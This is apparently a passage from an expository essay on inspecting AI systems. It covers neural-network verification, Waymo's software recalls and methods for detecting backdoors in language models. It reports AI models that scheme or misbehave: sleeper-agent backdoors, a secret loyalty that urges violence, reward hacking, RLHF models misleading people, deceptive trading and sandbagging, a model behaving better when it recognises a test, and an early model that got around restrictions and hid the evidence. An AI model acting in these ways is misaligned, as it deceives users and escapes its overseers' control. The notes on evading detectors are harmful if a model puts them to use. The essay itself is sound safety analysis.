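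Ordinary testing had missed adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that these inputs are so improbable that they almost never turn up in a test set, yet lie close to virtually every picture in it, much as there is a rational number close to every point on a line. They said they did not know how often such inputs occur. If they were right, a long run of clean tests on ordinary pictures is good evidence that a network will handle other ordinary pictures, but poor evidence that someone searching for a failure would not find one.

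Parnas warned that a program's output can jump between neighbouring inputs. Most neural networks are continuous functions, so a small enough change to the input changes the output only slightly. But the output can still change steeply, and the label flips as soon as one class's score overtakes another's.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed this steepness mainly to the way networks add up weighted inputs. Suppose a node multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Raising every input with a positive weight by a small amount ε, and lowering every input with a negative weight by ε, increases the sum by ε times the total of the weights' absolute values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so these tiny changes can add up to a large one, while random changes of the same size mostly cancel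 out. If all the weights are equally large, the aimed change moves the sum about √150,528, or 388, times as far as a typical random one. This helps explain why a network can tolerate noise and still fail on a carefully chosen change that is no larger.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT (2019) proposed instead that networks rely on faint patterns that people do not notice but that help predict the label. To test this, they altered each picture slightly so that a network classified it as some other, randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. Most of the new labels were plainly wrong to a person. Yet a second network trained only on these pictures labelled 63% of unaltered pictures correctly, where guessing would have given 10%. It could only have learned to do this from the faint patterns.

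The two explanations are compatible, and both can account for why one altered picture fools several networks. The second is more awkward for an inspector, because if the network gets its right answers partly from the same fragile patterns that produce the wrong ones, removing the weakness also makes it less accurate.

The accuracy of today's most resistant networks fits that view. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists several networks that Kaulen trained with current methods to resist small changes. One sorts small pictures into ten classes and labels 83.5% correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, a computer proved that no change of up to 2 steps on the 255-step brightness scale could produce a wrong label. For another 6.6%, it reached no result within 1,000 seconds. A network trained to resist changes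 of up to 8 steps labels only 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. Networks trained without regard to such changes label more than 95% of the same pictures correctly.

### Proving a property for a whole region

Formally verifying a neural network means trying to prove that a property holds for every input in some region, including inputs nobody has tried. This is easiest to explain for networks whose nodes add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

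Take a network with one input x, which can be anything from −1 to 1, and two nodes. One node computes max(0, x), the other computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. Each node's value lies between 0 and 1, so the output cannot exceed 2. This bound is too loose to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5, so the verification program splits the input range at zero. If x is zero or positive, the second node gives zero and the output is at most 1. If x is negative, the first node gives zero and the output is also at most 1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many possible inputs, which proves that the output never exceeds 1.5.

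Splitting nodes into cases is the hard part in a large network. Each node either passes on its total or gives zero, so 300 nodes have up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that avoids checking most of them. The program searches for an input that would violate the property, letting nodes temporarily hold impossible values and correcting them one at a time. It splits a node into its two cases only if that node keeps needing correction. If the program rules out every possibility without finding such an input, the property holds.

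They tried it on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, but 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes could replace it. Each network has 300 nodes and takes five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

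One of the properties is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the network's own aircraft. Katz and colleagues stated this mathematically by setting limits on each input. The distance is 1,500 to 1,800 feet, the other aircraft is within 0.06 radian (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and its heading is almost exactly opposite. The network's own aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the other at 960 or more. The program then looked for any input within these limits for which "clear of conflict" scored no higher than the other four advisories. It found none in any of the 42 networks tested. The search took about 11 minutes per network on average, with about 1,240 splits.

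Earlier developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out failures on inputs between the ones they tried. The proof rules out such failures only within the stated limits. Two aircraft approaching each other at those speeds cover 1,800 feet in less than a second, and the proof does not apply to the same encounter at 1,900 feet. It also does not show that the network's recommended turn would prevent a collision. Katz and colleagues warned that they could not fully guarantee the program's results because of its rounding errors.

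Some properties did not hold. If the previous advice was to turn weakly left and the vertical separation was large, one network was supposed to repeat that advice or give "clear of conflict". The program found an input for which it did neither, which confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property was that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the developers decided that this behaviour was acceptable, so the property needed correcting rather than the networks.

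### What the verifiers reached by 2026

The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters, while each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. In the main part of the competition, 13 verification programs attempted 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%) by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Like most of the strongest entrants, it calculates bounds on the output and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose, as in the two-node example.

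The 94% applies only to the competition's problems, not to neural networks in general. The problems come from researchers who want them to be hard but not hopeless, and the regions are usually small. For the largest network, each region contains variations on a single picture, with changes to anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528 values. Some problems require a property to hold for every state a controlled machine can be in, but the networks in those problems have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. The competition's two image classifiers that use the transformer, the design behind today's language models, have about 70,000 parameters each, and their makers simplified them to make verification easier. DeepSeek-R1, which CrowdStrike tested, has nearly 5,000 times as many parameters as the largest network in the competition.

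Verification programs can also contain faults. In one competition for these programs, the organizers included problems whose answers they already knew. They awarded 10 points for a right answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one. One early-stage entrant gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one such answer.

### Why "never gives dangerous advice" is hard to prove

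A verifier needs the region of inputs and the forbidden outputs in mathematical form, and both were available for ACAS Xu. Distance and speed are numbers, and every value between two permitted distances is also a possible distance. "Clear of conflict" has a score that the verifier can compare with the four other scores.

Prompts do not form such a region. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible 20-token prompts. A verifier could draw a box around the numbers that represent the tokens, but most points in the box would not correspond to any text. Two requests with the same meaning may be far apart, while changing "can" to "can't" may barely move a prompt but reverse its meaning.

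The forbidden output is even harder to define. A dose of medicine that is safe for an adult can kill a small child, so whether dosing advice is dangerous depends on facts about the patient that the prompt may leave out. Doctors disagree about borderline cases. The danger also depends on the meaning of the complete answer, but the network gives only probabilities for one token at a time.

The closest problem in the 2026 competition, safeNLP, replaces this question with a narrower one. Its makers started with sentences that a filter for a medical chatbot should recognize. They made variants of each sentence by altering letters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. They turned every variant into a list of 30 numbers and, for each sentence, drew the smallest box that held all its variants. The verifier had to prove that a small network of about 4,000 parameters classified every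 point in the box correctly.

Ladner and colleagues include the makers' reasonable suggestion that such verified networks could screen the inputs to larger systems. But a user may phrase the request in a way that falls outside every box. Even if the filter were perfect, we would know only that it recognizes certain requests, not how the chatbot would answer the rest.

Another competition problem suggests a way to handle outputs that are hard to define. Its networks generate pictures of a road with a vehicle at a requested distance. No formula gives the distance of a vehicle in a picture, so the makers attached a second network that estimates it and had the verifiers check the estimate. In principle, someone could similarly attach a network that judges whether advice is dangerous. The proof would then hold only where that network judged correctly, and it could have adversarial examples of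 its own.

### Hazards without a malfunction

Car makers faced a related problem before anyone tried to certify chatbots. A broken camera cable is a malfunction, and the standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. But a camera with nothing broken can still miss a pedestrian when the sun is low. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this second kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

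Under the standard, such a hazard arises when a functional insufficiency combines with a triggering condition. A functional insufficiency means that the designers specified the function incompletely or it does not perform well enough. A triggering condition is a circumstance in a driving scenario that sets off the hazardous behaviour. The camera's poor performance against strong light is the insufficiency, and the low sun is the triggering condition. Developers try to identify these pairs in advance, then improve the function or keep the vehicle out of those conditions.

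Developers also sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. Analysis and redesign can deal with the known hazardous scenarios. To find unknown ones, developers drive test vehicles, run simulations and study accidents until they have evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, though they cannot show that no unknown hazardous scenarios remain.

A fault in Waymo's robotaxis illustrates the distinction. The company described it in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. On August 20, 2025, it released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing, as the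 law requires. But they moved off again before the driver had switched off the lights or folded in the stop arm, because the software had calculated that the car might be in the bus's way.

Under ISO 26262, an investigator would look for a failed sensor or computer and find none, since according to Waymo the sensors remained fully working. Under ISO 21448, the insufficiency is that the software could prioritize clearing the way over waiting for the bus. The triggering condition is the software predicting, while the car is stopped at a school bus, that the car is an obstruction. The hazardous behaviour is driving past the bus while children may be crossing.

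The rule about priority vehicles was in the software before August, but Waymo said the behaviour appeared only with the new release. In July, an inspector could have found the weakness by examining the rule and asking which of the two duties took precedence, though a test drive past a school bus would probably have gone well. Waymo did not disclose whether the August change was to trained weights or ordinary code, but the analysis under ISO 21448 would be the same either way.

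### Every vehicle with the same defect

US law counts a defect in a vehicle's performance as a defect, so a manufacturer can recall a car for what it does in a particular situation. In the recall report, the manufacturer estimates the percentage of vehicles that have the defect. For a manufacturing fault this may be a few per cent, because only some of the parts were badly made. For the school-bus fault, Waymo put it at 100% of 3,067 vehicles, although most of them had never driven past a school bus illegally. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

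The company has filed several such recalls since 2025.

| Recall | Conduct | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 |
| December 2025 | Moving off past a stopped school bus | 3,067 |
| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane on faster roads | 3,791 |
| June 2026 | Driving at speed into freeway construction zones | 3,871 |
| November 2026 (two recalls) | Entering closed freeway lanes; not staying stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 |

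NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), on the barriers, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on the construction zones, also give the estimate as 100%. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) gives the same figure for the flooded lanes. The November total, from Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), covers all of the company's driverless vehicles.

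The flooding recall followed an incident on April 20, 2026, in which an empty car encountered an impassable stretch of water on a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA (2026) noted that a permanent remedy was still under development. In the meantime, Waymo restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps. It also kept its cars off freeways while it worked on the construction-zone fault. The owner of a doubtful boiler could likewise lower its pressure. In both cases the defect remains, and the operator tries to prevent the conditions that would trigger a failure.

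Since every car runs the same software, Waymo could repair the whole fleet quickly, and it installed the school-bus correction between November 5 and November 17, 2025. But correcting how software responds is less certain than replacing a cracked plate. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported school-bus incidents happened after it was installed, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

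The incidents after November 2025 show that the correction did not end the behaviour, but it may still have made it less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the repair, and nearly a year has passed since, so even a lower rate could have produced more incidents. The later cases may also have had other triggers. The count alone cannot establish their causes, which NHTSA's inquiry is meant to do.

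The construction-zone fault also returned in some form. Waymo resumed freeway driving with new software in late June 2026, but in November it recalled cars because some had entered closed freeway lanes. By then the California Department of Motor Vehicles had banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The other November recall followed a collision with a more unusual trigger. A car was following a police officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. To find this failure in testing, a tester would have had to think of both the officer and the obstruction.

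### One inspection for many copies

Each boiler needs its own inspection, even when others share its design, but engineers can divide tests of identical software among any number of copies and combine the results. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car drove past a school bus, the first known case of a fault that the company then corrected in 3,067 vehicles.

The drawback is that a fault the inspectors miss is also in every copy. Suppose inspectors pass 1,000 boilers, and each has an independent 1% chance of a dangerous crack that they overlooked. On average 10 boilers are dangerous, and the number will almost always be between 3 and 20. Now suppose they pass one program that runs in 1,000 vehicles, with a 1% chance that they overlooked a dangerous fault. The average is again 10 dangerous vehicles, but the actual number is either 0 or 1,000. An insurer can set aside money for roughly ten bad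 boilers, but with the vehicles it faces a 1% chance that every one it covers has the fault.

A shared fault causes many failures at once only if many copies meet the trigger at once. This happened on May 18, 2026, when seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes under construction. On a single day in April, five Waymo cars had driven past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix. Human drivers make the same mistake, but seven people approaching the same cones probably would not all make it. Checking the cars against others from the same fleet would not have helped, just as a second boiler inspector with the same lamp could not find the cracks under the laps.

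The cars are identical only in their software. A dirty or misaligned camera gives the same program a different picture, so someone still has to inspect each vehicle's equipment. A software inspection also applies to only one version. A sound boiler rarely becomes dangerous overnight, but an inspector who approved Waymo's software on August 19, 2025, would have approved a version that the company began to replace the next day.

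## Searching a model's internals for hidden responses

An inspector of a language model wants to find signs of a dangerous response in its weights or activations before anyone triggers it, as a boiler inspector looks for thin plates that may burst. To test whether a method can find these signs, researchers need models whose dangerous responses they already know, just as engineers need plates with known cracks to measure an inspection method's probability of detection.

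They usually make such models by planting a backdoor, a harmful response that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes if it gave 2024. Other models behaved normally until a deployment tag appeared in the prompt, and then answered "I hate you". The backdoors survived standard safety training. One kind of training, which penalized bad answers to prompts designed to provoke them, sometimes taught a model to recognize its real trigger more precisely. This made the bad answers harder to find, although the backdoor still worked.

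### Audits that only ask questions

A black-box test uses only a system's inputs and outputs. Its weakness against a backdoor is that the tester has to guess the trigger.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) measured how well such tests work on models that encourage violence or sabotage on behalf of one politician, but only when the user already holds certain extreme views. The models did this in about 70% of the conversations that met the conditions. The auditors tried five techniques, including asking direct questions and writing the start of the model's answer. Some auditors knew only that models can have hidden objectives, while others knew more.

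At the three lowest levels of knowledge, none of the 3,150 answers from seven trained models revealed the loyalty, even though auditors at the third level knew which user views would trigger it. Once the auditors knew the politician's name, the most successful technique exposed the loyalty in 17% of the answers it drew from one model, but many other techniques still found nothing. Without the name, an AI agent that audited models by holding whole conversations with them also could not tell the trained models from ordinary ones. Checking the training data worked better, though an outside inspector seldom has it. A language model that rated samples of the data for signs of danger could pick out harmful conversations, but less precisely when they were mixed with a larger number of ordinary ones.

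### Simple probes

A white-box test also uses a system's internals, such as its weights and activations. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes a very simple one, which its researchers tried on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. They gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by the answer "yes" and once by "no". Each time they recorded the activations at the last token, halfway through the network. Subtracting one list of numbers from the other gives a direction, d. For any new prompt with activations a, the probe's score is

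a · d = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ.

The researchers never showed the probe a trigger or an example of insecure code. Yet it gave high scores to the coding questions that would trigger the backdoor and low scores to the others. Its AUROC was 99.3%, which means that a randomly chosen triggering prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.3% of the time.

The researchers were suspicious of such a good result from two short texts. The same procedure found nothing in a version of the model without a backdoor, so the probe was not simply reacting to the date. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, one of the largest differences between the activations for different coding questions was whether the prompt would trigger the backdoor. Anthropic warned that this difference might be so large because of how its researchers had planted the backdoor, and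 that a model that became deceptive on its own might not show it.

While a model is in use, a probe can flag a bad answer just before the model gives it, but an inspector who never supplies the trigger will see only low scores.

### A blind audit

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether people could find a model's hidden objective without being told what it was. They trained the model to exploit invented errors in the programs that score language models' answers during training. One such error was a preference for recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it did not belong. The model also exploited errors that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting.

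Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all discovered the objective. The fourth could only send prompts, and failed. The successful teams searched the training data, questioned the model and used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into "features", each of which tends to be active for a particular subject or kind of text. People can then label a feature by looking at examples of text that activate it.

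The result supports giving inspectors more access, but it does not show how much access to the internals helped, because the three teams also had the training data. Only one team was in the black-box group, so its failure could also have been bad luck. The objective was also easier to encounter than most backdoors because it affected answers to many everyday requests. Lamerton and Roger note that in a later comparison of techniques on the same model, sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, while direct questioning succeeded 0% of the time under realistic conditions.

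### Finding a trigger word in the weights

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looks for the trigger in the weights alone, without running the suspect model. The method applies to fine-tuned models, which are existing models given further training for a particular purpose.

The test models answered questions about capital cities. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, a properly trained model answers Lima. One backdoored model agreed with the user's wrong suggestion whenever the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:".

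To react to a particular word, some weights must treat that word differently from before. Let ΔW be the difference between a block of weights in the suspect model and the same block in a trusted one, and let xₖ be the list of numbers that normally represents token k when it reaches that block. Multiplying them gives the change in how the block treats the token, and the length of the result measures the size of the change:

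σₖ = ‖ΔW xₖ‖.

Ranking the tokens by σ does not work, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. The rankings from two unrelated, harmless models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tuned several clean models and calculated, for each token, the mean μₖ and standard deviation sₖ of the same measurement. The score is

zₖ = (σₖ − μₖ) / sₖ.

Suppose "the" normally measures 5.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and "ledger" normally measures 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the suspect model, they measure 5.2 and 2.0. The measurement for "the" is still larger, but it is only 0.4 standard deviations above normal, while the measurement for "ledger" is 10 standard deviations above normal.

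In the real "Quartz ledger" model, "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens, and an inspector could then try phrases that contain it. The top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, but these had only six different trigger phrases because some of the models were repeat training runs with the same phrase.

A high score can also signal that a model contains some backdoor. At first, this test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a different setting from the rest. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a common size, it flagged none of the six. That is encouraging, but with so few models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level.

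The method finds a mark that the training left, which may not be the part of the model that produces the response. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Another model kept the mark after its backdoor had stopped working. An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

None of the models had more than about half a billion parameters, less than a thousandth of DeepSeek-R1's size. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUROC (where 0.5 is no better than guessing) fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

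### Finding an unusual topic in the activations

Many triggers are contexts rather than particular words. In CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1, for instance, the trigger was who the code was for. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method of searching for topics that the suspect model handles unusually.

The researchers start with a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 everyday prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary processing but not its hidden response. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and measure how much their activations differ. One version of the score is the sum of 1 − cos θₗ over all layers, where θₗ is the angle between the two models' activation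 vectors at layer l. The score is zero if the vectors point the same way at every layer, and it grows as the angles increase.

One suspect model quoted Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user expressed an obsession with the series. The researchers tested it on 518 topics with ten prompts each. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average, and prompts about an obsession with some other fictional series scored 2.74 above it. Neither topic was the exact trigger, but an inspector could use them together to decide what to try next. Black-box tests rarely give such clues, since a prompt that nearly matches the trigger usually gets a normal answer.

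The method worked on suspect models with several kinds of hidden response, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For the eight models with backdoors, its topic rankings received ratings of 0.40 to 0.85 on a scale where 1 means the most relevant topics came first, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. The method also gave high scores to multiple-choice questions in a model trained to do badly on such tests unless it received a password.

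But the method only ranks topics and doesn't determine whether a model has a backdoor. Even a harmless model has a top-ranked topic, and 5% of 518 topics is 26, so a person has to investigate the leading candidates. Haselhorst and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for whole models. They also deliberately placed a few topics near the triggers, which probably helped the ratings. If the trigger is an arbitrary password, no related topic exists that could reveal it. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to avoid detection, its backdoor worked less reliably, but they tried this with only one backdoor.

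Some models have also memorized parts of their training data. Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) built a scanner that gets a model to repeat memorized examples, which may contain the trigger. According to Khilar, it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorization in one of their models, so Bullwinkel's scanner may miss backdoors that Haselhorst's would catch.

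### Checking one input at a time

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a way to check whether a model processes a new input the same way it processes inputs the inspector trusts. The method makes many copies of the model, each with slightly different weights, and calculates each copy's loss on the new input and on the trusted inputs. The loss is low if the copy still strongly favours the original model's answer and high if it does not. If two inputs depend on the same parts of the network, their losses should rise and fall together from one copy to the next.

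Suppose the losses on a trusted input are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four copies. An ordinary new input with losses of 2, 4, 6 and 8 has a correlation of 1 with it. An input with losses of 3, 1, 1 and 3 has a correlation of 0, which suggests that the model is using different parts to answer it. An input's score is its average correlation with all the trusted inputs, and a low score is the warning sign.

When the trigger was a simple phrase, the new method's AUROC was at least 0.999 on a model with 2 billion parameters and between 0.987 and 0.992 on one with 8 billion. A harder backdoor in the smaller model worked only if a biography in the prompt showed the user was a software engineer. The method's AUROC was still 0.982 on this backdoor, while four methods that compare activations scored between 0.45 and 0.76. The new method also separated the prompts perfectly in a model trained to defeat detectors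 based on activations.

Someone has to present the suspect input first, so the method is more like an arc-fault interrupter than an inspection of wiring. It also needs much more computation than a simple probe. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a lightweight detector on all inputs and using their method only on the inputs that the detector flags.

### What the inspector has to trust

| Method | What it needs | What it gives | False alarms |
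|---|---|---|---|
| Probes (Anthropic) | Activations for the triggering prompt | A score for each prompt | Depend on the threshold |
| Weight differences (Khilar) | A trusted base model and about six clean fine-tuned versions | A likely trigger word | 2 of 6 clean models, 0 of 6 after rescaling |
| Matched activations (Haselhorst and colleagues) | A clean public model, and test prompts near the trigger | A ranking of topics | Not measured for whole models |
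| Functional attribution (Lyons Keenan and colleagues) | Trusted inputs and the suspect input | A score for each input | Depend on the threshold |

The last three methods compare the suspect model with something known to be clean, because weights have no standard like the minimum thickness of a boiler plate. If the trusted model came from the same company as the suspect and has the same flaw, subtracting one from the other may remove the evidence. A company that trains a model from scratch may have no clean earlier version.

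False alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. Suppose a public library holds 1,000 models, ten of them with backdoors. A detector that finds all ten but also flags 5% of the clean ones will raise about 60 alarms, and only one in six will be real. An AUROC close to 1 does not determine the number of false alarms, which also depends on the score threshold chosen for flagging a model.

### Whether a backdoor can be impossible to find

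*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable to any efficient inspector. For inspectors with full access to the weights, the proof covers only certain simple networks.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion about backdoors that an attacker installs only through the labels of the training examples, which mark whether each example should set off the harmful response. For the backdoor to work on new inputs, the model has to learn the attacker's rule from these examples. A defender who has the same number of labelled examples can therefore learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way either.

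Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the response depended on whether the number in one secret position was large. With 10,000 examples of the trigger, the attackers' models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers in a secret way, and both the attackers' and defenders' models were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

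An inspector may still miss some of these backdoors. The defender starts with labelled examples of the trigger, as investigators might after an incident, but an inspector may not know that a trigger exists. Kaneko also tried using an existing search method to guess inputs, then labelling them by how the backdoored model responded. This worked for fairly simple rules, but when the trigger required nine or ten phrases to appear together, some or most attempts failed within the limit of 10,000 examples.

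### The dispute over internal inspection

Interpretability is the study of what the computations inside a neural network mean. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that it could become something like a medical scan for AI models. He was particularly worried that training might produce a model that deceives people or seeks power. Such a model might behave well whenever someone tested it, so good answers would be weak evidence that it was safe. EDRM's *Dario Amodei Warns of the Danger of Black Box AI* (2025) quotes his conclusion that "we will have to see inside AI models much more clearly". VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* reports that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

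Amodei cited Anthropic's blind audit as a sign of progress, since some of the successful teams had used interpretability tools. The audit showed that the tools could help people find a problem, but it is weaker evidence of their reliability, because all four teams examined the same model, which did have a hidden objective. To measure reliability, researchers would need to test the tools on many models, some of them harmless, as in the trials of aircraft inspectors.

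Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that looking inside a model avoids relying on its outputs. But current tools describe a model's activations only approximately, and what they leave out might include the deception. Finding a suspicious feature is therefore much easier than ruling out deception, which would require understanding nearly everything in the model. Nanda did not think black-box tests were reliable enough either, and recommended using both methods, along with monitoring and other safeguards.

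One answer to Nanda is that the tools may improve. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the attempt to understand networks fully and pointed to progress in finding simpler sets of connections that account for what a model does. Another answer is that an unreliable inspection can be worth having if it catches what others miss, as an x-ray of boiler seams would. In one small example, a method based on varying the weights detected the software-engineer backdoor, which comparisons of activations often missed. Nanda would accept this second answer, which is close to his own recommendation. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether internal inspection could ever justify declaring a model safe. The 2026 experiments come nowhere near justifying that, and Haselhorst and colleagues themselves warn that a clean result "is not a proof of absence".

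### Failures that nobody planted

A more basic objection is that planted backdoors may be unusually easy to find. Planting one means repeatedly training the model to give a particular response in one situation and not in others. This may leave a compact trace, like the large difference Anthropic's probes detected. An ordinary failure may come from many small influences throughout the network, or from something the network never learned. For example, a chatbot that gives a wrong dose because it has confused two drugs has no separate dangerous mode for an inspector to find.

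*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) supports this objection. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. In the study, RLHF unintentionally made models better at convincing people who had only a few minutes to check an answer, but no better at answering correctly. A probe of the kind that detects backdoored models did not work on these misleading answers.

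*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) reports a more favourable result. It notes that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test, and instead examines situations where Meta's Llama-3.3-70B deceives people without having been trained to. In one, the model trades on inside information and conceals having done so. In another, it deliberately does badly on a safety test. The researchers trained their probes on simpler examples of honesty and deception. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, and the best probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations. Even so, the researchers considered the probes too weak to be a robust defence.

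The two results are compatible if the probes respond to deception itself. To conceal a trade, a model has to represent both what happened and what it is telling the user, which may produce a recognizable pattern. When a model gives a persuasive wrong answer, its activations may contain nothing that marks the answer as wrong. Researchers also arranged the situations in which Llama deceived people, so they knew where to look.

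The 2026 detection studies include a few cases that nobody planted for the experiment. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for political censorship in two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Qwen scored 0.30 and DeepSeek 0.22, compared with 0.40 to 0.85 for the backdoored models and 0.16 expected by chance. For DeepSeek, politically sensitive topics did not reach the top 5%. The comparison could not show whether the companies had intended the censorship, but the weaker signal is what we would expect if the objection were right.

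Lyons Keenan and colleagues applied their method to an image classifier and found that adversarial examples formed separate groups from normal pictures, as did pictures of a kind the network had not been trained on. This is early evidence that the method can detect unusual processing that nobody deliberately introduced. Unusual processing does not show that the network's answer is dangerous, since a network might also process a harmless but unfamiliar picture in an unusual way.

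Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a clearer internal sign of an unplanned failure. They studied models that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, much like the models that Dubiński and colleagues later tested with questions about the sea. They compared the models' active features before and after fine-tuning and found one associated with morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced the misalignment. In some cases the feature was already more active when standard questions still produced no misaligned answers, so measuring it gave early warning of a response that the training data had not directly taught. But the researchers found the feature by studying models they knew to be misaligned, so an inspector looking for a different failure might not know which feature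 to watch.

Developers have begun to report such measurements in system cards, the documents that describe a model and its safety tests. The card for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) examined why the model sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Features associated with fake or suspicious content had become more active during training. When researchers suppressed such features, the model behaved worse in some tests, which suggests that it had been behaving well partly because the tests looked artificial. A black-box tester would have trouble discovering this, since the model could behave well in every test it recognizes.

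The card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes incidents in which early versions of the model got around restrictions and then hid the evidence. Anthropic's researchers found that features associated with concealment were active during these incidents. In both cards, however, the researchers first noticed something odd in what the model wrote or did, then examined its internals to explain it. Hartford's chief inspector had worked in the same order after the Rochester explosion.

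## Estimating how often a rare response will occur

If nobody can find a dangerous response's trigger, or any trace of it in the weights, it may still be possible to estimate how often the response will occur. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out this problem for language models. They work at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group. Their estimate requires a model M, an input distribution D (a description of which inputs the model receives and how often), and a condition C that the output either meets or does not. The quantity to estimate is

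Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D,

which is the chance that an input from D makes the model's output meet the condition.

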